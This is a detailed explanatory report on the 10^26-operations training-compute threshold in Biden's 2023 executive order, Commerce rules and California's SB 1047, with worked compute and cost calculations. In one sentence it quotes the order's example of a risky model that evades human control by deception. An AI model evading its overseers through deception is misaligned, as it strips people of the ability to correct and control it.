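# The 10^26-operations threshold in US state frontier AI laws, before and after the federal order was rescinded

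## What 10^26 operations measures

A compute threshold is an amount of computing work above which the developer of an AI model has certain legal duties. The figure that recurs in American law is 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros, counted over the whole training of a model. President Biden used it in an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, and California, New York and Illinois have since put the same number into statutes. A later president can revoke an executive order, but only a legislature or a court can undo a statute.

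The legal texts attach different duties to the 10^26 threshold, but they all use the same unit, operations. Most arguments about the threshold are about what a count of operations can and cannot measure.

### Operations, totals and speeds

An operation is one step of arithmetic on two numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. Most AI training uses floating-point numbers, a computer's version of scientific notation, so the usual term is floating-point operation, or FLOP. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) compares compute to an abacus, where it is roughly the number of times the beads move. Many chips multiply and add in a single step, and some developers report their totals in these combined steps. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a public database of AI models, counts each combined step as two operations, according to its *Estimation*. Without that convention, two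 accurate reports of the same training run could differ by a factor of two.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights. In training, a computer repeatedly runs data through the model, measures the error in the output and adjusts the parameters a little. Training compute is the total number of operations in that process. It is like the distance a car has covered, while the operations per second that chip makers advertise are more like its top speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates the difference with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. At that rate, one A100 performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week, so reaching 10^26 would take one chip about ten thousand years, or about 530,000 chips a week.

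The abbreviations for total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) uses "FLOP" for the total and "FLOPS" for the speed, while *Beyond FLOPs*, by the Cravath lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, uses "FLOPs" for the total. Heim and Koessler prefer "FLOP" for the total and "FLOP/s" for the speed. The distinction mattered in the 2023 order, which set its threshold for models in total operations and a separate reporting rule for computing clusters in operations per second.

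### Estimating the total from the model

Developers can estimate training compute from two facts about a model, its size and the amount of data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, usually a word or part of one. The rule comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), a study of how language models improve with size.

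The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. On the way forward through the model, the computer multiplies an incoming number by each parameter and adds the product to a running sum, which takes two operations per parameter. On the way back, it works out how to change the parameters to reduce the error. This takes about twice as many operations, or four per parameter, because each layer needs two calculations, one for its weights and one for its inputs, as *CWM* (2025) sets out in its derivation.

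Take a model with 500 billion parameters and 33 trillion training tokens:

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) = 9.9 × 10^25

This is just under the threshold, and training on another half a trillion tokens would put the model over it. Neither input is unrealistic. The largest dense language models, which use every parameter for every token, already had more than 500 billion parameters when *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) appeared. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain who has duties under the EU's AI Act, include a worked example in the annex of a language model trained on 36 trillion tokens. That model has only 600 million parameters, so its training compute is about 1.3 × 10^23 operations, less than a seven-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold.

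Very different models can take the same number of operations to train. The 2022 paper found that a developer with a fixed amount of compute should increase model size and data in equal proportion, which in practice means about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10^26 operations is enough to train a model with roughly 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. But *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the ratio is best only for minimizing training error with a given amount of training compute. A developer who wants a model that is cheap to run has reason to train a smaller one for longer.

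For a "mixture of experts" model, which passes each token through only some parts of the network, the formula includes only the active parameters. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active for any one token, would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 operations. Using its total parameter count would overstate its training compute tenfold.

Kaplan and colleagues also left out the operations that relate each token to the others in the same passage, because there were relatively few of them in the models they studied. Their number grows with the length of the passage. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) checked how much the omission matters for Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta. The simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations and a detailed calculation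 gave 4.06 × 10^25, a gap of about 6%.

### Estimating the total from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach in practice. It is well below 100% because chips spend part of their time moving data or waiting for one another. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical for large training runs, and Erben and colleagues give a range of 20–60%.

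Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in the 16-bit number format that is common in training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s, the size that xAI's Memphis cluster reached in July 2024, would perform 4 × 10^19 operations per second and pass 10^26 in 29 days. The 16,384 H100s that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B would take almost six months at the same utilisation.

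Chips work faster with less precise numbers. An 8-bit format typically doubles the peak speed, so the 100,000 chips could reach the threshold in about half the time. Epoch AI does not adjust its totals for this, and the European Commission also tells developers to count every operation equally, whatever its precision.

The better method depends on who is estimating. Epoch AI prefers to count from the architecture where it can, because a hardware estimate usually involves guessing the utilisation. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware method for regulators, arguing that companies guard their architecture and training data more closely than their chip use. The two methods give similar results when all the inputs are known, and they usually agree to within a factor of two even with some guesswork.

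That is good enough for a chart but awkward for a legal threshold. The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. Under such a tolerance, a reported total of 9 × 10^25 could mean a true total of 1.17 × 10^26, which is above the US state threshold.

Disagreement over what to include can matter as much as errors of measurement. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of general data. They note that later fine-tuning usually adds about 1%, and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. If a developer trains on artificial data that it has generated and not made public, the Commission also counts the operations used to generate that data, including samples the developer discarded. The narrower count is harder to defend now than it was in 2024. Erben and colleagues report that by 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek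 had used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the first phase.

### Why lawmakers count operations

The main attraction of counting operations is that a developer can work out the total before a large training run begins, because such runs have to be planned in detail. Erben and colleagues think that a company would typically be sure of crossing a threshold one to three weeks before the final pre-training starts. Tests of a model's capabilities can't be run until the model exists, which is too late for a rule that applies during training, such as one requiring protection against theft.

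A count of operations is also a single number, so a company can tell whether a model exceeds the threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn criticize the metric but accept the need for a bright line, because a qualitative test with several parts would leave developers unsure whether the law applied to them. Outsiders can at least partly check the count too, because a cloud provider knows how many chips a customer used and for how long without looking inside the model.

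Training compute also tracks training cost, so lawmakers can use a compute threshold to spare small firms without naming them. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips for 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. That looks low. At 40% utilisation and their assumed price of $1.80 per hour for an H100, the cost is about $125 million. The two estimates differ for the same number of operations, which is one reason to treat a dollar threshold as a separate test from an operations threshold.

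Counting operations is useful only if compute is related to what models can do. The evidence that it is begins with the 2020 study, in which Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token. When they chose the best model size for each compute budget, loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times the compute thus cut the loss by about 11%, and the pattern held over many orders of magnitude. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes loss as falling smoothly and predictably with compute.

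Heim and Koessler link compute to risk through three imperfect correlations: compute with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. As loss falls steadily, a particular skill can improve suddenly or occasionally decline. How much harm a skill can do depends on who wants to misuse it and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds, but they call the number of operations a "very crude proxy" for risk.

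They conclude that a threshold should work as a first filter to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of those models should then largely determine which precautions the developer must take. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on a compute figure. On this reasoning, crossing 10^26 is a better reason to require reporting or testing than to impose a ban.

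### Where 10^26 falls on the scale

| Model or threshold | Operations | Multiple of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla (2022) | 5.9 × 10^23 | 0.006 |
| EU threshold for "systemic risk" | 10^25 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4 (2023) | about 2 × 10^25 | 0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | about 4 × 10^25 | 0.4 |
| US threshold | 10^26 | 1 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10^26 | 5 |

The value for Chinchilla, the model that the 2022 paper introduced, is calculated from its 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. The values for OpenAI's GPT-4 and xAI's Grok 4 are Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* implies the GPT-4 value by equating 10^29 operations with 5,000 times GPT-4's training compute.

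The estimate for GPT-4 is less certain than it looks. It rests on secondhand reports of the hardware and training time, and Epoch AI cites it as an example of its "speculative" grade, for which the 90% range extends to a factor of 31 in either direction. Taken literally, that range runs from 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26 and includes the threshold. The central figure is at least plausible. Press reports put the cluster at about 25,000 A100 chips. Assuming 35% utilisation over ninety days, both ordinary values, those chips would perform 2.1 × 10^25 operations.

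If the central figure for GPT-4's training compute is right, 10^26 operations was five times that amount. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of AI models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010. At that rate, a fivefold increase takes about thirteen months.

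## The federal order of 2023 and its rescission

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. The order covers many subjects, including hiring, housing, health care and the government's own use of AI. The 10^26 threshold appears in section 4.2, where Biden used the Defense Production Act, which lets a president demand information from industry for the national defence, to make some AI developers report to the Department of Commerce.

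The reports were to cover what training a company had under way or planned and how it protected that work from attack. They were also to cover who held the finished model's weights and how they guarded them, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. Section 4.2 did not stop a company from training or releasing a model above the threshold.

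### A default until Commerce chose a number

The reporting requirement applied to companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intent to. The order defined such a model as one trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and a wide range of uses, that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples are helping non-experts to make biological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and evading human control by deception. The definition doesn't include a count of operations. Companies had to report on training they were still planning, but they couldn't check most of these criteria until the model existed.

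Section 4.2(b) required the Secretary of Commerce to define, and regularly update, the "technical conditions" for the models and computing clusters that companies had to report. The Secretary had to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence before defining them. Biden set the initial thresholds himself, and they applied only "until such technical conditions are defined".

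The 10^26 threshold began as a default, which Commerce could have raised, lowered or supplemented with other technical tests without going back to the president. The section set no deadline for Commerce to choose its own conditions but allowed only 90 days for the reports to start, so the default was likely to be in use for some time.

The order contained four triggers:

| Section | Trigger | Who would report |
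|---|---|---|
| 4.2(b)(i) | A model trained with more than 10^26 operations | The developer |
| 4.2(b)(i) | A model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations | The developer |
| 4.2(b)(ii) | A cluster in one data centre with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second and links of over 100 gigabits per second | Whoever acquires, develops or possesses it |
| 4.2(c)(iii) | A model that needs more than 10^26 operations and that a foreign customer trains on a cluster of that kind | The US cloud provider |

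The cluster figure is a speed, while the others are total numbers of operations. A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second, such as 100,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days at full utilisation and in 29 days at 40%. Through the separate trigger for clusters, the government thus learned who owned machines that could produce a reportable model in about a month, whatever the owners were using them for.

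The biological threshold, 10^23 operations, is a thousand times lower than the general one, and the same cluster would pass it in about 42 minutes. Section 4.2 does not explain the gap, but an obvious explanation is that a model trained on DNA or protein sequences can be much smaller than a general language model and still be directly relevant to the design of biological weapons, the first risk in the order's definition. The order did not specify how much of the training data had to be biological for a model to count as using "primarily" such data.

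The order defined "operation" more loosely than the engineering formulas do. Its definition of a floating-point operation covered any mathematical operation "or assignment" involving floating-point numbers. Read literally, that would include copying a number from one place to another, which the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token leaves out. The order also left unclear whether a combined multiply-and-add step counts once or twice. These ambiguities would matter only to a company near the threshold, such as one planning a run at 9 × 10^25 operations. The threshold applied to "integer or floating-point operations", a phrase California's legislators later copied, so a developer couldn't avoid it by training with whole numbers.

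### The second use of the figure

Section 4.2(c) rested on a different legal basis, the national emergency over malicious cyber activity that President Obama had declared in 2015. In this section, Biden told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their machines to train a large model with "potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". Foreign resellers of American cloud services would have to pass on the same information about their own customers.

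Commerce was to decide which models had such capabilities. Until it did, a model counted only if it needed more than 10^26 operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met the 10^20 figure. The default rule would not have covered a foreign customer who trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on a cluster with half that capacity, but an American company doing the same would have had to report.

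This second clause comes closer than the first to treating 10^26 as a measure of danger. American developers who crossed the threshold only had to send information. For foreign customers, the order deemed any model past both thresholds to have potential for malicious use, without any test of what it could do. That finding was provisional, however, and its only direct consequence was a report.

### Why 10^26

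Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10^26. In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), which said that the minimum for reporting "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use" and cited Epoch AI's tracking of large models. This is good evidence of the threshold's effect eleven months after the order, but weaker evidence of what the drafters intended in October 2023, because BIS had inherited the threshold and was not explaining why it was chosen.

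It is still reasonable to infer that the drafters meant to set the threshold just above the models then on the market. All the order's compute figures are powers of ten. If Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4 is right, a threshold of 10^25 would have covered a model already in wide use, as the EU's threshold does. A threshold of 10^27 would have been about fifty times that estimate, and at the growth rate Epoch AI reports, developers would have needed more than two and a half years to reach it. 10^26 was therefore the natural choice among powers of ten for a president who wanted advance notice of the next generation of models without a dispute over the current one.

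The uncertainty of the estimate for GPT-4 weakens the inference. Officials may have had better figures from the company, or no precise figure in mind. The general threshold is also exactly a thousand times the biological one, which suggests that the drafters chose convenient round numbers, since careful measurement of the risks would be unlikely to produce that ratio.

### What Commerce did with the figure

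Commerce met the order's first deadline two days early, on 26 January 2024, when BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop dual-use foundation models. BIS needed a regulation to require continuing reports, and the September 2024 proposal was meant to provide one.

The BIS proposal kept the threshold at 10^26 operations. Any American company or individual, and anyone else located in the United States, would have had to notify BIS each quarter of any training run above that threshold that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. BIS would then have sent questions about security, ownership of the weights and test results, to be answered within 30 days. After a first notification, a company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year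 for all new respondents combined.

The proposal made the threshold easier to apply in two ways. The order's default had referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which was awkward wording for a duty to report plans. BIS instead referred to current and planned training runs. The proposal also specified that one combined multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so a developer whose software counted 6 × 10^25 combined steps would have been over the threshold, at 1.2 × 10^26 operations.

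BIS made more changes to the rules for clusters. It kept the peak speed of 10^20 operations per second but raised the minimum speed of the links between machines from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have excluded some clusters. It dropped the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre, so a company could not avoid reporting by spreading a well-connected cluster over several sites. Companies were also to calculate the peak speed "without sparsity", meaning without the higher speeds that chip makers advertise for calculations in which many of the numbers are zero. BIS left the 10^23 threshold for biological models out of the rule and planned a separate survey for those models.

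BIS estimated that the proposed trigger would reach between zero and fifteen companies, counting both models and clusters, and described all of them as "well-resourced technology companies". That is a wide range for an agency that had surveyed the leading developers eight months before. The clusters may have been part of the difficulty. Neither the order nor the proposed trigger specified a number format, and xAI's Memphis cluster was almost exactly at the 10^20 limit in 16-bit arithmetic but well over it in 8-bit.

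BIS did not expect the 10^26 threshold to last. It predicted that more companies would cross it over the next few years, though the Secretary's updates to the technical conditions might limit the increase. BIS invited comments on the thresholds until 11 October 2024, but for general models it proposed neither another number nor a formula for raising 10^26. Had BIS issued the rule in that form, 10^26 would no longer have been an interim figure, but the number would have stayed the same.

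### From reporting to export licences

In the last week of Biden's term, Commerce used the figure to impose a much heavier duty. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also created the first export control on AI model weights, classified as 4E091. BIS, in *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, described the control as covering certain advanced "closed-weight" models, whose developers do not publish the weights. The law firms Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, and Faegre Drinker, in *U.S. Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), both give the threshold as more than 10^26 training operations.

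A company would need a licence to send such weights abroad, and Morrison Foerster notes that applications faced a presumption of denial. There was an exception for companies based in listed favoured countries if they stored the weights securely.

The control applied to weights produced abroad as well as to those exported from the United States. According to the copy of the regulation in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, it covered a foreign company's weights if the company trained the model in a facility subject to American chip controls. Fine-tuning such a model abroad did not remove the control. American cloud providers were also warned that training a controlled model for a customer based outside the favoured countries created a "substantial risk" of an unlicensed export. The same concern lay behind section 4.2(c) of the order,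 but providers now also risked violating export law.

The rule also used the count of operations to limit fine-tuning. Foreign data centres with a special authorisation to receive American chips could fine-tune a controlled model without further permission, as long as the fine-tuning took no more than 25% of the operations used in the original training. For a model just over the threshold, the limit was about 2.5 × 10^25 operations, slightly more than the central estimate for all of GPT-4's training. The rule therefore allowed a large amount of further training on a finished model, even though it restricted the export of that model's weights.

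Within fifteen months, the same threshold went from triggering a report to triggering a likely refusal of a licence. The case for using it to refuse licences is weaker than the case for using it to require reports. Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds only as a first filter, whereas a presumption of denial relies mostly on the operation count, although an applicant could still try to overcome it.

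### The revocation and what it left behind

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, in an order that also cancelled many of Biden's other actions. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which required his advisers to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order. Agencies were then to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of American dominance in AI.

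The interim figure of 10^26 was still in place when the president who set it left office. The revocation then ended both of its uses in section 4.2, along with the instruction to Commerce to work out something better. Commerce had by then addressed the threshold for general models in two documents, the proposed reporting rule and the export rule, and had kept 10^26 in both. It had also proposed revised conditions for clusters but had not made them final.

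Trump's revocation of the Biden order removed the main purpose of the proposed reporting rule, which BIS had written to carry out section 4.2(a). BIS had also based the rule on the Defense Production Act and on a 2012 order that delegated the president's powers under the Act to Commerce. The revocation did not affect those powers, so Commerce could in principle still have required quarterly reports. But developers had no duty to report under the proposed rule unless BIS made it final.

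Because the export rule was already a regulation, issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, revoking the Biden order did not repeal it. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, traced what happened next in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision that Senator Elizabeth Warren had requested.

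The rule took effect on 13 January 2025, but companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May. On 13 May, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and had told its officials not to enforce it. It called the rule's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive". A year later GAO found that Commerce had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. The rule was still in the Code of Federal Regulations and legally in effect. GAO also concluded that the non-enforcement policy was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

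For eighteen months, therefore, the United States had an export control at 10^26 operations that remained law but that the responsible agency had promised not to enforce. A cautious company could not treat it as repealed, because a later change of policy might have revived enforcement. But it probably did not restrict any developer in practice.

Commerce replaced the rule in November 2026. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the new regulation formally rescinds the old one, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says it was published and took effect on 19 November. Commerce also removed the control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

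The new rule again addresses foreign companies' remote use of American chips, but it measures hardware. Exporters need a licence to supply a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies based in China and certain other countries. Commerce calculates the units by multiplying a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 750 H100s. The calculation doesn't include the customer's total training operations, so a company can exceed the limit without training a model.

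## California's SB 1047 adds a cost condition, 2024

California legislators took up the 10^26 figure while the federal order was still in force. Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 on 7 February 2024, just over three months after President Biden signed the order. The bill, ultimately titled the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), went through twelve versions before it reached Governor Gavin Newsom in September.

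SB 1047 attached much heavier duties to the 10^26-operations threshold than the federal order had. Before training a "covered model", a developer would have had to write a safety plan, secure the model against theft and build the ability to shut it down. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026. The definition of a covered model determined which companies these duties would apply to, and legislators changed it three times between June and August.

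| Version | Newly trained models | Fine-tuned copies of a covered model |
|---|---|---|
| Before 5 June | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance | Original developer responsible, without limit |
| 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | Original developer responsible up to 25% of the original training compute |
| 20 June | Same | Covered in their own right from 3 × 10^25 operations |
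| 22 August and final | Same | Covered in their own right from 3 × 10^25 operations, if the cost exceeds $10 million |

### What the bill took from the order

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 2 April, confirms that the bill used the same threshold as the order. It also includes Wiener's reasons for the figure, which are absent from the order. He argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute and that the largest models so far had probably used only about 10^25 operations. Safety testers had not found hazardous capabilities in those models but had seen "warning signs" that much larger ones might have them. Wiener therefore thought it prudent to test any model trained with more than 10^26 operations before release.

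His argument supports a threshold somewhere above the training compute of early 2024 models, but it would justify 5 × 10^25 about as well as 10^26. The federal precedent more likely explains the exact number.

The bill also took its definition of a computing cluster from the order. Legislators copied the order's two figures, 100 gigabits per second for the links and 10^20 operations per second for the peak speed, and kept them from the spring versions to the final text. They left out the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre.

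SB 1047 would have imposed broader duties on cluster operators than the order's rule for cloud providers, which concerned only foreign customers. An operator would have had to identify any customer who used enough computing power to train a covered model, assess whether the customer intended to train one, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut down the customer's machines.

### The "similar performance" test

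Until June, a model could be covered without reaching 10^26 operations. Under the second test in the bill's 16 April text, a model was covered if it was trained with enough computing power that it "could reasonably be expected to have similar or greater performance" compared with a model trained in 2024 with more than 10^26 operations. Developers were to judge performance by benchmarks commonly used for leading models. An early version also included models that scored lower on a particular benchmark but had similar general capability.

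This second test was meant to keep the law from going out of date as training became more efficient. If by 2027 a developer could match the performance of a 2024 model with a tenth of the compute, a model trained with just over 10^25 operations would have been covered. At 2024 prices such a run cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

The year in the definition mattered because it kept the standard of performance fixed as the compute needed to reach it fell. In the 20 March version, the first test also included the words "in 2024", which, read literally, would have limited the 10^26 threshold to models trained that year. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis describes this wording as left over from earlier drafting, and Wiener agreed to remove it.

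A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected that there was "little to no certainty" about what the definition meant in practice. It predicted that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year. It also argued that the definition was both too broad and too narrow because it equated size with risk, when a small model could be more dangerous than a large one.

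The Senate Judiciary Committee accepted the complaint about vagueness and asked in its analysis who would decide which benchmarks were the common ones. Wiener promised to clarify the definition. A more basic problem was that, by Wiener's own account, no model had yet used 10^26 operations, so in April 2024 a developer would have had to compare its planned model with one that did not exist.

### The $100 million condition

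On 5 June, legislators replaced the performance test with a cost condition. A covered model now had to be trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing power that cost more than $100 million. The amendment addressed the complaint about vagueness, because both conditions were numerical. It also addressed start-ups' fear that the law would apply to them as training became more efficient.

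Akin Gump's *California Introduces Senate Bill 1047* (2024), a law firm's note from the week the bill was introduced, had already given $100 million as the minimum cost of training a 10^26 model. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, a page on a website supporting the bill, used the same estimate to show how few companies the early version would affect. In June, the supporters' estimate became a legal condition. If the estimate was right, the condition would exclude no model above 10^26, at least at first. It also gave small companies a figure to compare with their own budgets.

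The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a staff analysis for a hearing on 18 June, cited the cost condition in denying that the bill would create "exorbitant costs for startups". It stressed that the $100 million was part of the definition and that only a future act of the legislature could change it.

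Some of the bill's supporters thought the amendment weakened it too much. The blogger thezvi, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, called the change "The Big Flip" because it replaced "or" with "and". The earlier bill would have covered more models each year as training methods improved, whereas the new one would cover fewer, because $100 million would buy more operations as computing became cheaper. "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," he wrote, and he expected the cost of 10^26 operations to fall below $100 million before the end of 2024.

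### When the dollars decide

The final text, which the California Legislature passed at the end of August, required developers to reasonably assess the cost of training, using average cloud prices on the date training began. A company that owned its chips therefore had to value their use as if it had rented them. Because the price was fixed at the start of training, a developer could determine whether a model met the cost condition before the run began, when its first duties applied.

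The cost depends on the chips' peak speed, their utilisation and the hourly rent:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

A chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, about that of an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations an hour at 40% utilisation. At that rate, 10^26 operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which cost about $139 million at $2 an hour. A newer chip that was 2.5 times as fast and rented for $3 an hour would need about 28 million hours, at a cost of about $83 million.

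| Chip and price | Utilisation | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that $100 million buys | Condition that decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^15 per second, $2.00 an hour | 40% | $139 million | 7.2 × 10^25 | Compute |
| 10^15 per second, $1.80 an hour | 40% | $125 million | 8.0 × 10^25 | Compute |
| 10^15 per second, $1.80 an hour | 50% | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 | Either |
| 2.5 × 10^15 per second, $3.00 an hour | 40% | $83 million | 1.2 × 10^26 | Cost |
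| 2 × 10^15 per second (8-bit), $2.00 an hour | 40% | $69 million | 1.4 × 10^26 | Cost |

Heim and Koessler assumed the $1.80 price for an H100, and the $2 and $3 prices are illustrations. The last row is for the same chip as the first row, running 8-bit arithmetic.

A model had to meet both conditions, so the harder one to meet decided whether the law applied. In the first row, that was the compute condition. A developer who used 9 × 10^25 operations would have spent $125 million and still been outside the law. With the newer chip, a developer could use 1.1 × 10^26 operations for $92 million and also be outside the law, because the run cost too little. For a chip of H100 speed at 40% utilisation, the cost condition becomes the harder one to meet once the rent falls below $1.44 an hour.

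thezvi supported his prediction with rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Clark had put the cost of 10^26 operations at $70 million, or $110 million on the older A100 chips. These figures are difficult to reproduce with ordinary assumptions. At 40% utilisation, $70 million implies a rent of about $1 an hour for an H100, and $110 million implies about 50 cents for an A100. On the assumptions in the first two rows, the compute figure still decided in 2024. But the margin was small, and a cheaper or faster chip would have been enough to reverse the result.

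The estimated cost depended on the developer's assumptions, because the bill did not specify a type of chip, a number format or a level of utilisation. A developer who assumed that the chips in the H100 run always worked at full speed would estimate $56 million instead of $139 million. That would be hard to defend as a reasonable assessment, since cloud providers charge for time whether or not the chips are busy. But a developer who trained in 8-bit arithmetic could honestly report $69 million for the same number of operations.

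A low assessment could also have reduced a developer's penalties. For the most serious violations, the final text capped the fine at 10% of the market cost of the training compute for a first offence and 30% for later ones. The cap on a first fine for the $139 million model would have been about $14 million.

The bill would still have covered the largest models in its first years, so thezvi's verdict that the 10^26 requirement was dead is too strong for that period. A model trained with 5 × 10^26 operations would have cost about $417 million on the newer chip and met both conditions. He himself expected the largest models to soon cost far more than $100 million. The bill would have lost coverage later, and among smaller models. If computing became ten times cheaper than in the first row, $100 million would buy 7.2 × 10^26 operations. A model trained with as much compute as Epoch AI estimates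 for Grok 4 would then have fallen outside the law.

### Fine-tuning and open-weight models

The bill also needed a rule for who was responsible for a model after someone else modified it. Such a rule matters most for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download and change.

In the April text, a "derivative model" included any modified copy of another model, and only an "entirely independently trained" model was excluded. Most of the duties fell on the original developer, who also had to guard against harm from derivatives. A company that published its weights could thus have been responsible for a model that someone else had trained much further. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would face liability for "downstream uses over which they have no control" and that this would discourage them from publishing their models. It wanted the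 user who intended the harm to be liable instead.

Under the amendments of 5 June, a model fine-tuned with more than 25% of the original training compute no longer counted as a derivative, as MultiState explains in *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. thezvi, who had suggested a similar rule, thought it fixed the bill's biggest problem. The drawback was that anyone fine-tuning a model needed to know how much compute had gone into the original, so the original developer had to provide enough information to work out the limit.

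Two weeks later the Assembly committee replaced the percentage with a fixed number, 3 × 10^25 operations. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least that much compute became the developer of a new covered model and took on all of a developer's duties. Orrick's *California Looks to Regulate Cutting-Edge Frontier AI Models* (2024) and Foley & Lardner (2024) describe this version in their July summaries.

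The two rules set the same threshold for an original model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, because a quarter of that is 3 × 10^25. For larger models, the fixed rule shifted responsibility sooner. If the original model had used 10^27 operations, the first developer would have remained responsible until someone else added 2.5 × 10^26 operations under the percentage rule, but only 3 × 10^25, or 3% of the original compute, under the fixed rule.

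The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection adopted the fine-tuning threshold but doubted that it was set correctly. The original developer was responsible for any fine-tuning below the threshold, which could use nearly a third as much compute as the model's original training. The committee's analysis cited a leaked and possibly unreliable figure of 13 trillion training tokens for GPT-4, along with OpenAI's guidance that 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, are enough to begin changing a model's behaviour.

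If each token takes about the same number of operations in both kinds of training, the equivalent for a 10^26 model is about 1.5 × 10^18 operations, roughly 20 million times less than the bill's fine-tuning threshold. Changing a model's behaviour does not necessarily make it dangerous, but a small amount of fine-tuning may be enough to remove its safeguards. The committee concluded that the original developer might be unable to guarantee safety across such a wide range.

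By 22 August, legislators had also added a cost condition for fine-tuning, which had to cost more than $10 million. At the two prices worked out above, 3 × 10^25 operations cost about $42 million and $25 million, so at first the condition would have excluded nobody who reached the compute figure. It would have started to exclude developers only when the price of 10^26 operations fell below about $33 million. Its immediate benefit was that a company with a fine-tuning budget under $10 million could be sure it would not become the developer of a covered model.

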